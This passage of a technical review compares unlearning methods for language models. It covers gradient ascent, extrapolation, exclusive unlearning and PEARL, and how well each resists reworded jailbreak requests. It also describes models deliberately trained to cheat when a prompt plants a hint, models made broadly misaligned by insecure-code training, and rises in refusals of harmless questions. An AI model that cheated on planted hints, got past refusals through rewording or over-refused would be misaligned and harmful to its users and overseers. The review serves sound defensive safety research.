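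An ablation on TOFU suggests that some of MOX's advantage over ascent comes from the anchor. Without the anchor, the two methods scored within 0.01 of each other on nearly every measure, although the anchor's effect was also only a few hundredths.

MOX did little to prevent relearning. On a test of hazardous knowledge where the original model scored 5.21, further training raised the MOX model's score from 0.54 to 3.82 and the ascent model's from 1.53 to 4.88. The two scores rose by almost the same amount, and the MOX model's ended lower because it started lower.

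### Whether the opposite move has the opposite effect

Descent is stable, but subtraction and extrapolation both assume that if one change in the parameters makes an answer more likely, the reverse change makes it less likely. Huang and colleagues justify this by observing that a trained network is approximately linear near its current parameters. The approximation gets worse with distance, and setting α = 4 moves the parameters four times as far from the original as training moved the copy.

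For example, suppose a shift of δ changes a harmful answer's logit by δ + 0.1δ², and the copy is at δ = 1. Extrapolation then changes the logit by −0.9 at α = 1 and by −2.4 at α = 4. At α = 8 the change is only −1.6, so the harmful answer is more likely than at α = 4.

Extrapolating further also magnifies small errors on normal text. KL divergence grows with the square of the shift, so if the copy has a divergence of 0.01 on normal data, the extrapolated model would have about 0.16 at α = 4 and 0.64 at α = 8. This may be why MOX lost some of the knowledge it was meant to keep at α = 8 on MUSE-News.

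The evidence for the assumption is mostly that the edited models behave as intended. The MUSE-News results are the most direct evidence, because the knowledge to forget fell steadily as α rose, while the knowledge to keep hardly changed up to α = 4. Huang and colleagues also found that extrapolation moved the model's parameters in a similar direction to NPO, but this doesn't show how the model's answers changed.

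Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different image tasks are nearly perpendicular, which should limit the damage that subtracting one does to another. But vectors for similar tasks overlapped more, and explaining how to do something dangerous is much like explaining how to do something harmless, so subtracting the first may damage the second. For harmful answers, Liu and colleagues tested only a coefficient of 1, so their results don't show how large a coefficient a developer could safely use.

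Huang and colleagues tried five values of α between 0.5 and 8 and adopted 4 as their default, apparently based on the same benchmarks that they report. A developer could choose α more carefully with little extra effort, because changing it requires no new training. Computing five extrapolated versions of Llama 2 7B took 4.7 seconds, so most of the work would be generating and judging each version's answers to prompts set aside for choosing α.

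## A 2026 test on reworded harmful requests and medical skill

The 2023 experiments showed that the effect of ascent carries over to unseen harmful questions, but those questions were direct. People can also reword a harmful request to get around a model's refusals, and no forget set can contain every wording. *Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) tested ascent on reworded requests in models meant for medical use.

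They used four instruction models, which had already learned to refuse many harmful requests: Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 with 1 and 7 billion. The forget set held 40,000 harmful examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. The anchor was ordinary cross-entropy on 40,000 medical instructions and answers. Training minimised

λ · forget loss + (1 − λ) · anchor loss

with λ at 0.6 for three models and 0.95 for the smaller OLMo model. The forget weight was therefore 1.5 or 19 times the anchor weight, far more than in the 2023 runs without mismatch.

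The researchers compared ascent against four alternatives: medical fine-tuning alone, preference training (DPO) on 40,000 pairs of responses, the subtraction method SKU, and Eraser. Eraser applies ascent to harmful answers and surrounds each prompt with random text, so that the model learns to withhold the answer whatever else the request contains. The original method in *Eraser* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) also has two KL anchors and a cap on the ascent, but Sasaki and colleagues kept only the random text.

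The test had 317 direct harmful questions in two sets. Combining each question with 20 rewordings gave two further sets, of 2,000 and 4,340 requests. A single safety classifier judged all the responses.

### Ascent stopped direct questions but not reworded ones

After gradient ascent, none of the four models gave a harmful answer to a direct question. The original models had answered at most 8.8% of these questions harmfully, so there was little harmful behaviour to remove. Many reworded requests still drew harmful answers. The table gives the percentage that did in each of the two sets.

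| | Original | Medical fine-tuning | Preference training | Ascent | Eraser | SKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.5 / 51.1 | 48.6 / 52.6 | 6.7 / 5.3 | 21.0 / 22.9 | 17.2 / 16.0 | 11.9 / 10.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.1 / 10.2 | 60.3 / 58.9 | 3.5 / 2.5 | 25.5 / 23.3 | 0.7 / 0.3 | 7.6 / 5.7 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 14.2 / 11.1 | 39.2 / 52.6 | 20.8 / 20.1 | 22.5 / 22.9 | 7.3 / 6.5 | 6.2 / 5.7 |
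| OLMo 2 7B | 29.2 / 26.6 | 45.9 / 45.6 | 28.6 / 25.8 | 42.1 / 41.9 | 45.1 / 40.3 | 7.0 / 6.5 |

On three of the four models, reworded requests succeeded more often after ascent than before any training. The likely cause is the cross-entropy anchor, which can weaken a model's existing refusals while it protects a skill. Medical fine-tuning alone made the same three models much easier to misuse, presumably because it trains a model to answer every instruction. Compared with medical fine-tuning alone, ascent more than halved the success rate on both Llama models and cut it substantially on the smaller OLMo model, but hardly changed it on the larger one.

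For most methods, the rates on the two sets are very close even though the underlying questions differ, so success seems to depend more on the rewording than on the question. A rate of 42% could mean that about 8 of the 20 rewordings nearly always worked. The test used thousands of requests but only 20 rewordings, so it gives limited evidence about new rewordings.

The next table gives average accuracy on four multiple-choice medical tests, in percent.

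| | Original | Medical fine-tuning | Preference training | Ascent | Eraser | SKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36.7 | 38.2 | 37.1 | 39.0 | 37.2 | 33.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42.9 | 45.0 | 50.1 | 47.0 | 45.0 | 42.0 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 33.9 | 35.7 | 35.1 | 35.6 | 37.6 | 37.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 50.6 | 48.0 | 48.8 | 46.3 | 45.8 | 48.2 |

(Another table in the paper gives 47.7% for the original Llama 3.2 3B.)

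For every model, the score after ascent was within two percentage points of the score after medical fine-tuning. Guessing would score roughly 25%, and the 1-billion-parameter models scored close to that, so the tests could detect little damage in them. The tests also cover the subject that the anchor protects. Sasaki and colleagues report no broad test of ability for the ascent models in the paper or its appendices.

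### Preference training did better on some models and worse on others

With medical data as the anchor, preference training resisted reworded harmful requests better than ascent on all four models. Its lead was about 21 percentage points on Llama 3.2 3B and about 15 on Llama 3.2 1B and OLMo 2 7B, but only two or three on OLMo 2 1B. Ascent did slightly better on direct questions, where models given preference training still produced harmful answers up to 2.8% of the time. On multiple-choice questions, each method scored higher on two of the four models. Ascent's summaries of patients' questions were closer to the reference summaries on all four.

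The researchers repeated the experiment with mathematics problems as the anchor, and each method did better on two of the four models. Ascent cut the success rate of reworded requests to below 1% on both 1-billion-parameter models, compared with 12% to 20% for preference training. Preference training did better on Llama 3.2 3B, with a success rate of 5% to 9% compared with 9% to 11% for ascent, and on OLMo 2 7B, with about 27% compared with 42%.

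On Llama 3.2 1B, both experiments used the same forget set and λ, but changing the anchor from medicine to mathematics cut the rate after ascent from about 22% to under 1%. This may be because mathematics problems protect a narrower range of language than medical instructions do. Ascent could then have damaged the model's answers to nearly everything else, including reworded harmful requests. A test of general ability would have shown whether this happened.

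Both methods might have done better with other settings. The published λ for ascent is the same as for the researchers' own method on every model, and their sensitivity tests cover only their own method. For preference training, they tried values of the constant b between 0.1 and 0.3 and chose 0.3 because it preserved the target skill. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) varied this constant on Llama 3.1 8B. A large value let 24.1% of one group of reworded requests succeed, and a small value only 0.2%. But the small value also raised refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous from 8.8% to 35.6%.

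### A detector supplied the refusals

Like Yao and colleagues, Sasaki and colleagues replaced gibberish with a fixed refusal, and they did so before judging the responses. For each prompt, the model generated 256 tokens, and the researchers measured how close its next-token distributions were to uniform at 32 randomly chosen positions. If the distributions were close enough, they replaced the response with "I can't answer the instruction." They applied this rule to ascent, Eraser and their own method.

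The measure simplifies to the average entropy of the token distributions, which is zero if the model always gives one token all the probability and about 11.8 if it gives all of Llama 3.2's tokens equal probability. The threshold was 5, which corresponds to a choice among about 150 equally likely tokens. Text that repeats one word with probability near 1 has low entropy, so this rule would miss it.

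The replacement probably had little effect on the harmful rates, because a classifier would rarely flag random words. Lowering the threshold to 3 or 1 changed the rates for the researchers' own method on Llama 3.2 1B by at most 0.1 percentage points. But the model still produced the gibberish, so the study does not show that an unlearned model can refuse fluently. The researchers do not report how many responses the rule replaced.

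### Whether the effect of unlearning carries over

*Eraser* shows that general damage to a model can easily look like a defence. Lu, Zeng and colleagues applied gradient ascent to random tokens instead of harmful answers in a safety-trained Llama 2 7B. The success rate of one type of reworded request fell from 19.6% to 5.4%, while average accuracy on seven general benchmarks fell from 63.6% to 61.7%. When they added Eraser's anchors, accuracy recovered and the success rate rose back to 19.0%. With real harmful answers and the same anchors, the success rate was 0.6% and accuracy was 63.8%. Forgetting harmful text therefore contributed to the full method's defence.

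The same group tested the 2023 ascent method, stopped early, against four types of rewording. Harmful answers rose from 20% to 30% with one type and from 25% to 32% with another. They fell from 41% and 67% to 15% with the other two.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues got much better results by combining an NPO-like loss with training on written refusals and ordinary dialogue. They used only 100 harmful questions and no rewordings in training. On 100 unseen questions with hand-written rewordings, the success rate fell from 74.2% to 1.7% on Mistral 7B and from 67.8% to 0.8% on Llama 3.1 8B. Training on the refusals and dialogue without the unlearning loss left the rate at 27.3% on Mistral and 54.3% on Llama, so the refusals and dialogue alone do not explain the gain. An automated attack that adapts its wording still succeeded 26% of the time on Mistral and 15% on Llama. The Llama model also refused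 29.6% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, up from 4.0%.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues argue that harmful answers to dissimilar requests share opening phrases and practical steps, so making some of them unlikely also affects the rest. Sasaki and colleagues offer a reason why this can fail. In a two-dimensional plot of Llama 3.2 1B's internal activations, rewording moved harmful requests towards ordinary ones, and some of the reworded requests then escaped the effect of ascent. Such plots can distort distances, so this evidence is only suggestive.

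The two findings are compatible because the methods differ. Ascent gives a model no alternative answer, while the method of Zhang, Yang and colleagues also trains it to refuse. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) tried NPO without safe responses as a defence against reworded requests, but dropped it because it still worked poorly after much tuning. In *Decouple to Forget* (2026), which tested adversarial wording on TOFU's invented authors, ascent and NPO still suppressed the facts, but text quality collapsed.

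### Forgetting everything outside one subject

Sasaki and colleagues' own method, exclusive unlearning, needs no harmful examples. The developer specifies only what the model should keep, and training pushes its predictions on everything else towards uniform. The forget loss is the average log-probability of text x that the model itself generates:

L_forget = E[log p(x)] = KL(p ‖ uniform) − T log V

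Here E is the average over generated texts, T is the length of the text in tokens and V is the size of the vocabulary. Lowering this loss raises the entropy of the model's predictions. Unlike the loss in ordinary ascent, this loss is bounded, and it reaches its minimum of −T log V when every token is equally likely.

Although the formula resembles ascent on generated text, training has to use the entropy of the whole distribution. Reversing the update on each sampled token would have no effect on average, because the decreases in a token's logit when the model samples it cancel the increases when the model samples something else. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, a step of size 1 that raises entropy changes the logits by −0.23, +0.09 and +0.14. The least likely token's logit gains most, whereas ascent favoured the second most likely token.

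An earlier Japanese paper by the same group, *排他的逆学習* (佐々木, 中山 and colleagues, 2026), directly compared gradient ascent with a related bounded loss on Llama 3.2 1B. The group applied the bounded loss to text that the model had generated before training. When they replaced that loss with gradient ascent, the model lost much of its medical and mathematical skill. The paper was not peer reviewed.

In the main study, at most 0.3% of reworded requests and 1% of direct ones succeeded after exclusive unlearning with a medical anchor. The four models' accuracy on the medical tests was 36.1%, 44.7%, 35.4% and 47.5%, at most 2.2 percentage points lower than after medical fine-tuning alone. GPT-5 also rated written answers to medical questions on a five-point scale, and the average ratings were within 0.06 points of those after medical fine-tuning.

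The method also removes harmless abilities. The table shows accuracy on school mathematics problems and on a multiple-choice general-knowledge test, where guessing would score 25%.

| | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after | General knowledge, before | General knowledge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 0.5% | 31.3% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.5% | 0.0% | 39.3% | 29.8% |
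| OLMo 2 1B | 42.7% | 1.1% | 34.5% | 24.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 71.3% | 0.4% | 44.2% | 23.1% |

Some abilities close to medicine declined less. For example, OLMo 2 7B's score on elementary science questions fell from 76.3% to 47.9%. These figures are consistent with Sasaki and colleagues' recommendation to use the method only for specialised models.

They describe it as robust to the choice of λ, but this holds better for the two larger models. With the medical anchor, those models gave harmful answers to at most 0.5% of requests in any set at every value tested. On OLMo 2 1B, harmful rates on direct questions were 3% to 12% at values from 0.2 to 0.8, all above the original model's, and fell to 1% or less only at 0.95. On Llama 3.2 1B, these rates were 9.0% and 11.5% at λ = 0.2, and zero at 0.6.

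The generated text also has to cover a wide range of possible requests. Llama 3.2 1B generated user requests of 64 tokens, each followed by a reply. Shortening these generated requests to 16 tokens raised the success rate of reworded harmful requests from at most 0.3% to between 33% and 40%.

Fine-tuning a model on 400 ordinary instruction examples undid much of the protection, and about 40% of attacks then succeeded. The researchers conclude that their method suppresses harmful abilities without fully erasing them, and they recommend it only for models that will not be trained further.

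## A 2026 test on models trained to cheat or to misbehave broadly

The medical test used models that already refused most direct harmful questions. He et al. trained models to misbehave, then compared gradient ascent with supervised training and reinforcement learning as ways to stop the misbehaviour. Some of these models cheat when a prompt contains a hint, and another gives harmful answers to a wide range of ordinary questions.

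### The cheating models and their forget set

The cheating models are versions of GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B trained on 2,000 multiple-choice questions with worked reasoning by GPT-5. The researchers placed a hint pointing to a wrong option before 80% of the questions. The hint could be a line of grading code, a data field with the "verified" answer, a professor's supposed opinion or a system note. For these questions, the training response starts with ordinary reasoning, breaks off to mention the hint, resumes the reasoning and ends with the wrong option.

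For ascent, the forget set was 500 hinted questions with these cheating responses, and the cross-entropy anchor used questions without a hint.

These data do not show the model what it should do when it sees a hint, so it can satisfy both losses by failing on every hinted question and answering the others normally. Yao and colleagues warned of the same kind of shortcut when the forget set and the normal data differ in format.

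Most of each cheating response in the forget set is sound reasoning towards the correct option, because the researchers only inserted a few sentences about the hint and changed the conclusion. If ascent covered the whole response, as the paper's description suggests, it also made sound reasoning less likely after a hint. He and Glass dealt with a similar problem by exempting common words from ascent. Applying ascent only to the inserted sentences and the final answer might help here, but the paper does not test this.

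### Why a broken model gets a good exploit rate

The test used 200 new questions, each with and without a hint. The main measure is the exploit rate:

exploit rate = (questions answered correctly without the hint, but with the planted option when the hint is there) / (questions answered correctly without the hint)

Suppose a model answers 80 questions correctly without a hint. If it switches to the planted option on 56 of them when the hint appears, its exploit rate is 70%. If it writes gibberish whenever a hint appears, its exploit rate is zero, the same as for a model that ignores hints and answers correctly.

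He, Jiang and colleagues say in an earlier version of the paper, *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, that this measure separates cheating from general ability. They argue that a model that outputs random letters could have a low rate of following hints but a high rate of switching to the planted option. This seems to be a mistake, because a model that guesses among ten options would pick the planted one about 10% of the time on either measure. The exploit rate leaves out questions that the model cannot answer without a hint, but it does not show whether the model can still answer the rest once a hint appears, which can be checked by measuring accuracy on hinted questions.

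### Ascent failed in opposite ways on the two models

The table gives averages over three runs of each method, in percent.

| | 20B, no hint | 20B, hint | 20B, exploit rate | 4B, no hint | 4B, hint | 4B, exploit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.5 | 43.0 | 26.1 | 53.8 | 42.9 | 19.8 |
| Cheating model | 45.5 | 14.0 | 70.3 | 46.8 | 9.7 | 71.9 |
| Ascent with an anchor | 56.8 | 31.8 | 44.7 | 39.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
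| Supervised training | 57.2 | 51.1 | 5.9 | 47.4 | 45.6 | 3.9 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 56.1 | 50.8 | 6.6 | 25.1 | 1.3 | 74.8 |
| GRPO after supervised training | 56.0 | 48.6 | 7.2 | 40.8 | 41.6 | 1.3 |
| PEARL | 58.7 | 55.4 | 2.0 | 49.7 | 48.1 | 1.6 |

After gradient ascent, GPT-OSS-20B still cheated on 44.7% of the questions it could otherwise answer, well above the original model's 26.1%. Its accuracy without a hint recovered almost completely, but this may be due to the anchor, which trains the model on questions without hints.

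On Qwen3-4B, the exploit rate of 0.6% is the lowest in the table, but the model answered only 0.7% of hinted questions correctly. Random guessing among ten options would have picked the correct option and the planted one about 10% of the time each, so the model was probably not giving usable answers. Accuracy without a hint also fell to 39.5%, below the cheating model's, although the anchor was meant to protect these questions.

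Supervised training on 1,000 other hinted questions, each paired with sound reasoning and the correct answer, cut the exploit rate to 5.9% and 3.9% in the two models. Both then answered hinted questions more accurately than the originals had.

The paper's method, Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (PEARL), extends GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt, scores them, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. A model that has mostly stopped cheating rarely begins a cheating response, so GRPO gives it little practice in recovering from one. PEARL collects cheating responses in advance, cuts them off at random points, and has the model continue from these partial responses as well as from the prompt alone. It scores only the new text, with +1 for the correct option and −1 for the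 planted one.

Reinforcement learning lowers the probability of bad responses with the same kind of gradient as ascent, but it also raises the probability of better responses in the same group. Because it samples from the current model, it seldom further lowers the probability of a response that has become rare, whereas ascent keeps lowering the probability of the same recorded responses.

Training with rewards alone, using GRPO without supervised training, failed on Qwen3-4B, which He and colleagues attribute to too little contrast among the sampled responses. The cheating model answered 9.7% of hinted questions correctly, and at that rate about two thirds of groups of four responses would contain no correct answer to reinforce.

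The methods differed in their data as well as their losses. Supervised training had correct answers to hinted questions, and reinforcement learning had an answer key. Ascent had only bad answers to hinted questions, although its anchor contained good answers to other questions. The results give a developer who has the correct answers a strong reason to train on them. They are less informative about the case Yao and colleagues had in mind, where no good answers are available.

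### Ascent on the insecure code and on the harmful answers

The model that misbehaves broadly is a version of GPT-OSS-20B fine-tuned on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. Such training can make a model malicious on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In the new experiments, the model suggested expired medications to a bored user. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, credit Betley and colleagues with discovering the effect in GPT-4o.

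To measure the effect, He and colleagues collected 100 responses to each of eight open-ended questions. GPT-4o-mini scored each response from 0 to 100 for how well it agreed with human values, and responses scoring below 30 counted as misaligned. Training on insecure code raised the share of misaligned responses from about 1.5% to 29.5%.

The researchers tried two forget sets of 500 examples each. One held the insecure code that had caused the problem, and the other harmful answers from the misaligned model. They used the same learning rate and anchor weight as in the hint test. They describe the normal data only as "clean", so it is unclear what the anchor covered.

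The next table also shows each model's results after the researchers trained it on insecure code again, with 2,000 and then 18,000 examples. "Score" is the average alignment score.

| | Misaligned, at first | Misaligned, 2,000 | Misaligned, 18,000 | Score, at first | Score, 2,000 | Score, 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% | 83.2 | 64.2 | 49.4 |
| Ascent on insecure code | 4.3% | 9.4% | 14.1% | 79.2 | 74.3 | 68.2 |
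| Ascent on harmful answers | 32.1% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 52.3 | 69.2 | 57.2 |
| Supervised, safe answers | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% | 81.1 | 77.4 | 68.9 |
| Supervised, secure code | 4.6% | 11.3% | 16.8% | 82.1 | 68.3 | 52.1 |
| GRPO after supervised training | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% | 85.6 | 84.9 | 83.2 |
| PEARL after supervised training | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 88.8 | 88.6 | 87.5 |

Ascent on the insecure code at first did nearly as well as supervised training on 500 safe answers written by Claude Opus 4.6, with a rate of 4.3% compared with 3.8%. That gap is smaller than both the variation between runs and the disagreement between judges. With three other models as judges, the rate after supervised training ranged from 3.8% to 12.1%. This is ascent's best result in the study, because lowering the probability of bad code improved answers to questions unrelated to code.

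However, the anchor may have caused much of the reduction. Fine-tuning on secure code, a remedy from Wang and colleagues, reduced the rate to 4.6% without ascent. In a similar experiment described in *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), 35 steps of training on secure code or correct health advice realigned a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code. A run with only the anchor would have shown how much the ascent contributed.

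The content of the normal data can matter a lot. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025), two 7-billion-parameter models were trained to unlearn their refusals on one subject and began to misbehave on others. Adding a cross-entropy loss on a small amount of normal data from the affected subjects largely restored the models' behaviour on those subjects.

Ascent on the harmful answers, which is closer to the 2023 method, failed. The misaligned share was 32.1%, no better than before, and the average score fell from 66 to 52.3. Some of this may reflect incoherence rather than misalignment, because the judge had to score every response it didn't label as code or a refusal, including gibberish. Gibberish lowered the harmful rate in the 2023 experiments, but it may have raised the misaligned share here.

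He and colleagues report no separate coherence score that could settle the question. They also used the multiple-choice questions to test general ability, but show the ascent results only in a bar chart. They judge that PEARL preserved ability best, with 53.3% accuracy without a hint, compared with 55.2% for the original model. In a smaller experiment on Qwen3-8B, both forms of ascent had poor alignment scores even when the share of misaligned responses looked acceptable.

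### What further training brought back

When GPT-OSS-20B trained on 2,000 more cheating examples, its exploit rate rose from 5.9% to 35.5% if it had first gone through supervised training, and from 2.0% to 21.8% if it had first gone through PEARL. On Qwen3-4B, supervised training resisted that many examples better than PEARL did.

Exploit rates eventually rose with further training after ascent too, although in the earlier version of the paper, He and colleagues wrote that they rose after every method except ascent. Both versions explain in a footnote that ascent had made the model's responses incoherent. Further fine-tuning restored normal ability, and with more examples the exploit rate kept rising. An incoherent model has to relearn how to answer before it can cheat, so a flat exploit rate early in retraining does not show that unlearning has lasted. The footnote probably applies mainly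 to Qwen3-4B, since GPT-OSS-20B still did about as well as the original model on questions without a hint.

The failed GRPO run gives another reason not to trust a broken model's exploit rate, because the rate did not predict how the model would behave once repaired. When He and colleagues trained the broken Qwen3-4B model on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, its accuracy without a hint rose from 25.1% to 50.8% and its exploit rate fell from 74.8% to 5.2%. They did not report this test for ascent. Supervised training on the same reasoning examples nearly doubled the exploit rate of GPT-OSS-20B, from 5.9% to 11.1%, although the examples contained no cheating.

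In the insecure-code model, by contrast, misalignment returned about as fast after ascent on the insecure code as after supervised training on safe answers. Misalignment reached 14.1% with 18,000 examples, compared with 26.5% for the original model given the same training, so ascent had left some resistance.

The comparison reverses with very little retraining. In the earlier version's single runs, retraining on 500 examples (about four updates) raised misalignment from 5.0% to 9.0% in the ascent model, but only from 1.5% to 2.5% in the original model.

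After gradient ascent on the harmful answers, retraining on insecure code at first improved the model. The share of misaligned answers fell from 32.1% to 12.7%, and the average score rose from 52.3 to 69.2. The same data had made the original model malicious, so the improvement probably came because training on any coherent text repaired damage from ascent. Training on more examples then raised the misaligned share to 23.1%.

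### Whether one ascent setting is a fair test

He and colleagues used the same ascent settings on both cheating models, but the results suggest that each needed a different change. GPT-OSS-20B kept cheating while its other answers stayed intact, so a higher learning rate or a longer run might have helped. Supervised training used four times the learning rate for about the same number of updates. Qwen3-4B lost the ability to answer hinted questions, which suggests using a lower forget weight or stopping earlier. The researchers had saved intermediate versions, so they could have tested stopping earlier without more training.

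Chance is unlikely to explain either failure. The three runs on each model gave fairly consistent results, and the single runs in the earlier version gave exploit rates close to those, at 46.1% and 0.3%. The only learning rate the paper varies is the one for retraining after suppression.

Supervised training worked on both models without separate tuning, so ascent's sensitivity to its settings is a disadvantage. The researchers gave PEARL more attention, varying how many responses it sampled and how many cut-off responses it used. They also did not try a KL anchor, which Yao and colleagues had found better than cross-entropy, or NPO, whose gradient shrinks as unlearning proceeds and might have avoided damaging Qwen3-4B.

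Better settings would probably reduce the damage but not remove the trade-off. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that methods aimed specifically at making bad outputs less likely usually lower average performance somewhat.

Even with tuning, ascent would still have less information than the other methods had. The missing experiment is to add correct answers to hinted questions to the normal data and run ascent at several forget weights, including zero. The zero-weight run would be ordinary supervised training, so if cheating fell further at the other weights while accuracy stayed the same, the further fall would be due to ascent.
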